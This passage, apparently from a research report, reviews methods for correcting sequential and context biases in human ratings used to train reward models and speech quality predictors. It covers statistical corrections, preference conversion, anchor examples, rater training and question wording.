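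Developers can also use statistical methods to try to correct ratings they already have. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, treat a rater's actual impressions as a hidden sequence and the ratings as a distorted record of it. They use a conditional random field, a statistical model that infers the most likely impressions from the whole sequence of ratings. Psychological theories of relative judgment limit which patterns the model can learn.

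In a task where people estimated lengths, so the right answers were available, the correction reduced the error in their judgments by over 20%. A model that makes this correction only has to predict the combined effect of the previous item and the previous rating. It doesn't have to separate the two effects, which Kramer and Jones argued a regression can't do reliably.

The method depends on earlier items affecting later ratings in a stable way, and it needs training examples with known answers. Those are available for the length of a line, which can be measured with a ruler, but not for the quality of a poem. A developer could instead average the ratings of many people who each see the items in a different random order, but this requires many extra ratings. A correction learned from line lengths might also be wrong for chatbot answers.

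Suppose a developer believes that each extra point of quality in the previous output lowers the next rating by 0.2. A rater gives an output a 5 right after seeing one that was 3 points better than average, so the developer corrects the 5 to 5.6. If raters on this task instead show assimilation, with each extra point raising the next rating by 0.1, the developer should have lowered the rating to 4.7, and the correction has tripled the error from 0.3 to 0.9.

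### A model of sequential evaluation

Wang and Pananjady's method needs no examples with known answers, but makes strong assumptions about how people rate. In their model, a rater compares each item with the earlier ones and reports its rank among them:

score = rank among the items so far / (number of items so far + 1) + random error

A higher rank is better. The first item gets about 0.5 whatever its quality, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. As the session continues, scores get closer to the items' true percentiles. This resembles the rank part of range-frequency theory, except that the rater knows only the items seen so far. Wang and Pananjady prove that, when the order is random, this scoring method minimises the expected squared error in estimating the final ranks. A conscientious rater who knew nothing about the items beforehand would therefore have good reason to use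 it.

Suppose five items arrive in the order below, where 1 is the worst and 5 the best.

| Position in the session | True rank | Rank so far | Score without random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Raters can give the last item a lower score than the first even when the last is better. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers a series of circles in which the last was larger than the first. At the end, 25 workers correctly remembered this, but 16 of them had given scores that did not reflect it, so forgetting can't fully explain the error.

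The correction rebuilds the ranking one item at a time. For each score, the algorithm finds the rank that would best explain it and inserts the item there. The last item scored 0.33, which multiplied by 6 is about 2, so the algorithm puts it second from the bottom, between the first and second items, which gives the true order.

If the items arrive in random order and no score is off by more than δ, the theorem guarantees that the expected error in rank, averaged over the items and divided by their number, is at most a constant times δ. When the noise is small and the list is long, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Sorting by raw scores has no such guarantee for each item, because the first item's score stays near 0.5 however accurate the rater is. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so a developer can't use it to calculate the error for a particular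 session.

Real workers' scores fit the model only loosely. When 240 workers judged five circles in every possible order, the raw scores already ranked the circles well, and the algorithm made the ranking worse. The workers gave larger circles higher scores even in the first position, perhaps because they had seen some shapes in the instructions or could compare the circles with the screen.

Wang and Pananjady extended the model by adding imaginary earlier items to represent what a rater already knows. Adding more of these items makes the algorithm change the raw order less. In the experiment where workers first saw five small or large circles, the algorithm did better than the raw scores with 5 or 10 imaginary items, but had a large error with none. Developers would have to estimate the right number from items whose true order they know, or perhaps by checking which number makes different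 raters' rankings agree best. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the result to identify cases to review, without automatically replacing the original scores.

The method requires no extra ratings once a developer has chosen the number of imaginary items. But it only ranks items within one session, so it can't show whether round 3 was better than round 1. It also assumes that raters contrast each item with earlier ones, and would increase the bias where raters show assimilation instead.

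### Constants for raters, sessions and datasets

A simpler correction is to estimate a separate constant, or intercept, for each rater or session and subtract it. If two raters judge the same outputs and one averages a point more than the other, subtracting each rater's average removes the difference. This also works when raters judge different outputs, provided the developer assigned the outputs at random.

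The constants used to correct each rater's scores are easy to compute but noisy. If a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of 20 scores has a standard error of 0.22 points. Statisticians often move such estimates part of the way towards the overall average, so that a few unusual scores don't lead to a large correction.

An intercept for each round also removes real improvement between rounds. In the bridging example, subtracting each round's average turns both 3.7 and 6.3 into zero, which removes 4 points of progress.

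An intercept also fails if the shift depends on quality. *MOS-Bias* reports that male listeners rate speech higher than female listeners do, and that the gap shrinks as quality improves. Subtracting the average gap would therefore correct bad recordings too little and good ones too much. *MOS-Bias* finds this kind of difference hard to remove by simple calibration.

AlignNet allows for more complicated differences between datasets. Pieper and Voran developed it to train speech quality predictors on several listening tests at once. One part, AudioNet, estimates a recording's quality on a common scale. The other, the Aligner, uses this estimate and the dataset's name to predict the score that listeners in that dataset would give.

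The common scale needs a fixed point, so the developer chooses one trustworthy dataset with a wide range of quality as the reference. The Aligner must leave AudioNet's estimates for that dataset unchanged. The developer first trains AudioNet on the reference dataset alone, then continues training on all the datasets together. AudioNet stays fixed for the first pass through the combined data so that the Aligner learns the differences between scales before AudioNet can adapt to them.

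Pieper and Voran tested this on nine smaller datasets and four larger ones. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores across all datasets in each group.

| Training method | Nine smaller datasets | Four larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the datasets | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Estimate a scale and shift for each dataset | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Train on the reference dataset first, then on all | 0.84 | 0.94 |
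| The same, with the Aligner | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Correcting for differences between datasets clearly helped, but much of the gain came from training on one dataset first. With the larger datasets, the Aligner added nothing to the overall correlation. These figures compare predictions with each dataset's own scores, so they show that AlignNet can learn how the listeners in each test used the scale, but they don't directly test whether its common scale is right.

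The Aligner has about 1,100 parameters, less than 0.1% of the whole network, and didn't noticeably lengthen training. In principle, a developer could use the same design for a reward model by treating each training round as a dataset. But AlignNet works best when similar recordings appear in several datasets, because differences in their scores then show how the scales differ. If every round-3 answer were better than every round-1 answer, the system would need a few bridging items to estimate how much the standard had changed.

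### Turning scores into preferences

A developer can keep only the order of two scores from the same listener, as Cooper describes, instead of estimating the differences between scales. In *Preference-based training framework for automatic speech quality assessment using deep neural network*, Hu, Yasuda and Toda (2023) trained a model on these orderings and used it to rank speech systems. Its rankings had a correlation of up to 0.941 with the true order of average scores, compared with 0.932 for a similar model that learned from the scores directly.

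The gain is statistically significant but small. In a simulation, using pairs from the same listener instead of from any two listeners raised the correlation by up to 0.03 when there were few comparisons and only slightly when there were many. A later framework, E2EPref, which *UrgentMOS* (2026) cites, also uses preferences to reduce bias in direct scores.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale in *From Scores to Preferences*. Their benchmark, MOS-RMBench, turns six collections of speech ratings into pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair come from the same collection, so differences between the collections' scales cancel out. A reward model trained on the pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss picked the higher-scoring clip 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for one trained to predict the scores. On the collection neither model had trained on, the figures were 77.7% and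 72.2%.

This comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the task used in the test. The correct answers also came from the same listening tests as the scores. If context had distorted the order of two clips within a listening test, a model that reproduced the wrong order would be marked correct. All the models performed poorly on pairs with close average scores, which are also the pairs whose order a small shift can reverse.

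Conversion assumes that the reference point, R, was the same for both scores, which may not hold even within one session. Using only consecutive ratings leaves less time for R to change. In Wang and Pananjady's model, the scores of two neighbouring items are always in the right order apart from random error. Under the updating rule, however, a strong output lowers the next one's score, so even neighbouring scores can be in the wrong order.

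Using only neighbouring pairs would also discard most of the pairs. Each listener in Hu and colleagues' training data scored about 138 clips, which makes 9,453 possible pairs but only 137 neighbouring ones. The loss of information is proportionally smaller, because all 9,453 pairs come from the same 138 scores. Converting scores to pairs also discards the overall level of quality, as direct comparison does.

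*PrefSQA* (2026) raises the further objection that the listeners were scoring single clips when they produced these labels, and might have chosen differently if they had heard the two clips together. Researchers often rely on converted scores because there are few public datasets of direct comparisons for speech. In *Unifying Listener Scoring Scales*, Hu, Yasuda and colleagues (2025) use comparisons for another purpose, to learn one scale for all listeners instead of averaging their scores.

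### Mixed sessions, fixed examples and trained raters

Developers can also keep the reference point from moving by interleaving outputs, which means mixing good and bad outputs, or old and new ones, in the same session so that raters judge them all in the same context. For a comparison between two models, this is usually enough if the order is random.

Comparing rounds is harder, because the new outputs raise the average. In the bridging example, the average quality rose from 3 in round 1 to 7 in round 3. If half of every session came from a fixed set with an average quality of 5, the session average would rise only from 4 to 6. With w at 0.35, the fall in ratings would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.7. To keep the session average at 5, the developer would have to add outputs averaging 7 in round 1 and outputs averaging 3 in round 3.

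Half of the ratings would then go to outputs the developer already knew about, although some of these could also serve as bridging items. Very bad outputs also make raters score the good ones closer together, as the speech tests showed, so the developer may miss small differences between them. A mixed session also doesn't change what raters see elsewhere, and someone who uses an excellent chatbot at home may bring that standard to work.

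Zamaraeva and colleagues were mainly interested in papers from 2026 but interleaved some from 2019 for a related reason. How common a category is in a sample can change how readily people apply its label, so annotators who rarely see an annoying phrase may start to call milder ones annoying. One annotator still seemed to grow more sensitive over time, so the researchers compared rates between groups of papers only within each set of labels.

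A cheaper method is to use fixed anchor examples, where the developer shows raters the same few outputs, with their scores, at the start of every session. This assumes that raters keep consulting the examples and understand them the same way each time. Anchors can also bias scores, but a constant bias does less harm to comparisons between rounds than a changing one. Anchors become less useful once most new outputs are better than the best example, since raters must then decide for themselves what a higher score means. Before replacing an example, a developer should have two groups of raters score the same outputs, one using the old set of examples and the other using the new set, to measure how much the change shifts the scores.

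Training raters works best when the range of quality is stable. Wang and Pananjady mention graders of essays for the GRE, a graduate school admission test, who read essays full-time and gradually learn the whole range of quality. Their supervisors can slip in essays with agreed scores and give feedback when a grader deviates. AI developers could do the same, but each round of model training changes the range that raters have to learn. Feedback also only teaches raters to match the agreed scores, which may themselves reflect the context in which someone set them. The interviewers Radbruch and Schiprowski studied showed the contrast effect whether or not they had been trained, so ordinary training may not remove it.

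### Interfaces that steer raters

Another option is to change the question or the screen so that people judge in the way the training algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with pairs of short clips from a simple driving game. They first taught everyone the scoring rules, under which the car loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

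They tried to get people to choose either the clip with the higher total reward or the one with less regret. Regret is measured by comparing the car with a perfect driver, as in the regret-based model described earlier. Choosing between these rules partly means choosing a reference point, because total reward is calculated without that comparison.

In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's total reward or regret. In the next, participants learned to calculate one of these numbers and practised using it. The researchers also tested whether this training carried over to a different game with a spaceship. In the last experiment in the table, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

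| Change | People per group | Followed total reward more closely | Followed regret more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| New question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Showing people the numbers had a clear effect, but a developer normally can't do this, because calculating them requires the reward function that the ratings are supposed to reveal. Training is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training did not carry over because calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people. People without training also followed the regret rule fairly closely already, which left less room for improvement.

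Changing the question takes the least effort of any change, but its effect is the least predictable. In a version of the game with random events, neither of two new questions had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one significantly moved people towards a rule it was not meant to encourage. The statistical tests compared single choices, but each trained participant made 50 of them and each group had only nine or ten people, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

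The learned reward function did not always improve when people's preferences followed a rule more closely. Training people to use regret helped the algorithm learn rewards that led to good driving, but training them to use total reward in the same game made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in what an algorithm can learn from preferences based on total reward.

None of these experiments tried to reduce the influence of earlier items. A developer could test whether a different question reduces it by asking some raters "How good is this answer?" and others "How useful would this answer be to someone who saw no other?", then estimating w for each group. If w were 0.35 with the first question and 0.1 with the second, the new wording would remove most of the shift without any statistical correction.

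Such changes may shape people's preferences as well as measure them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the changes affect only how people express their preferences, and leave the underlying reward function alone. This is plausible in their game, because they had told participants what every coin and move was worth. Someone rating advice about a family quarrel has no list of what each outcome is worth. If the developer asks which answer has better immediate outcomes, the rater may give less thought to the long term and could come to believe that it matters less.

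The original question isn't neutral either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed their answers when they thought they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A developer therefore has to choose some wording, and how much it can acceptably steer raters depends on their role. In Coyne's terms, raters who extend the designers' judgment can reasonably follow the designers' rule. But if raters are supposed to speak for the public, teaching them the rule first could make the public seem to agree with the designers. To check for a lasting change, the developer could ask trained and untrained raters the same neutral question a few weeks later. If their answers still differed, the training would have changed more than the way they answered one question.
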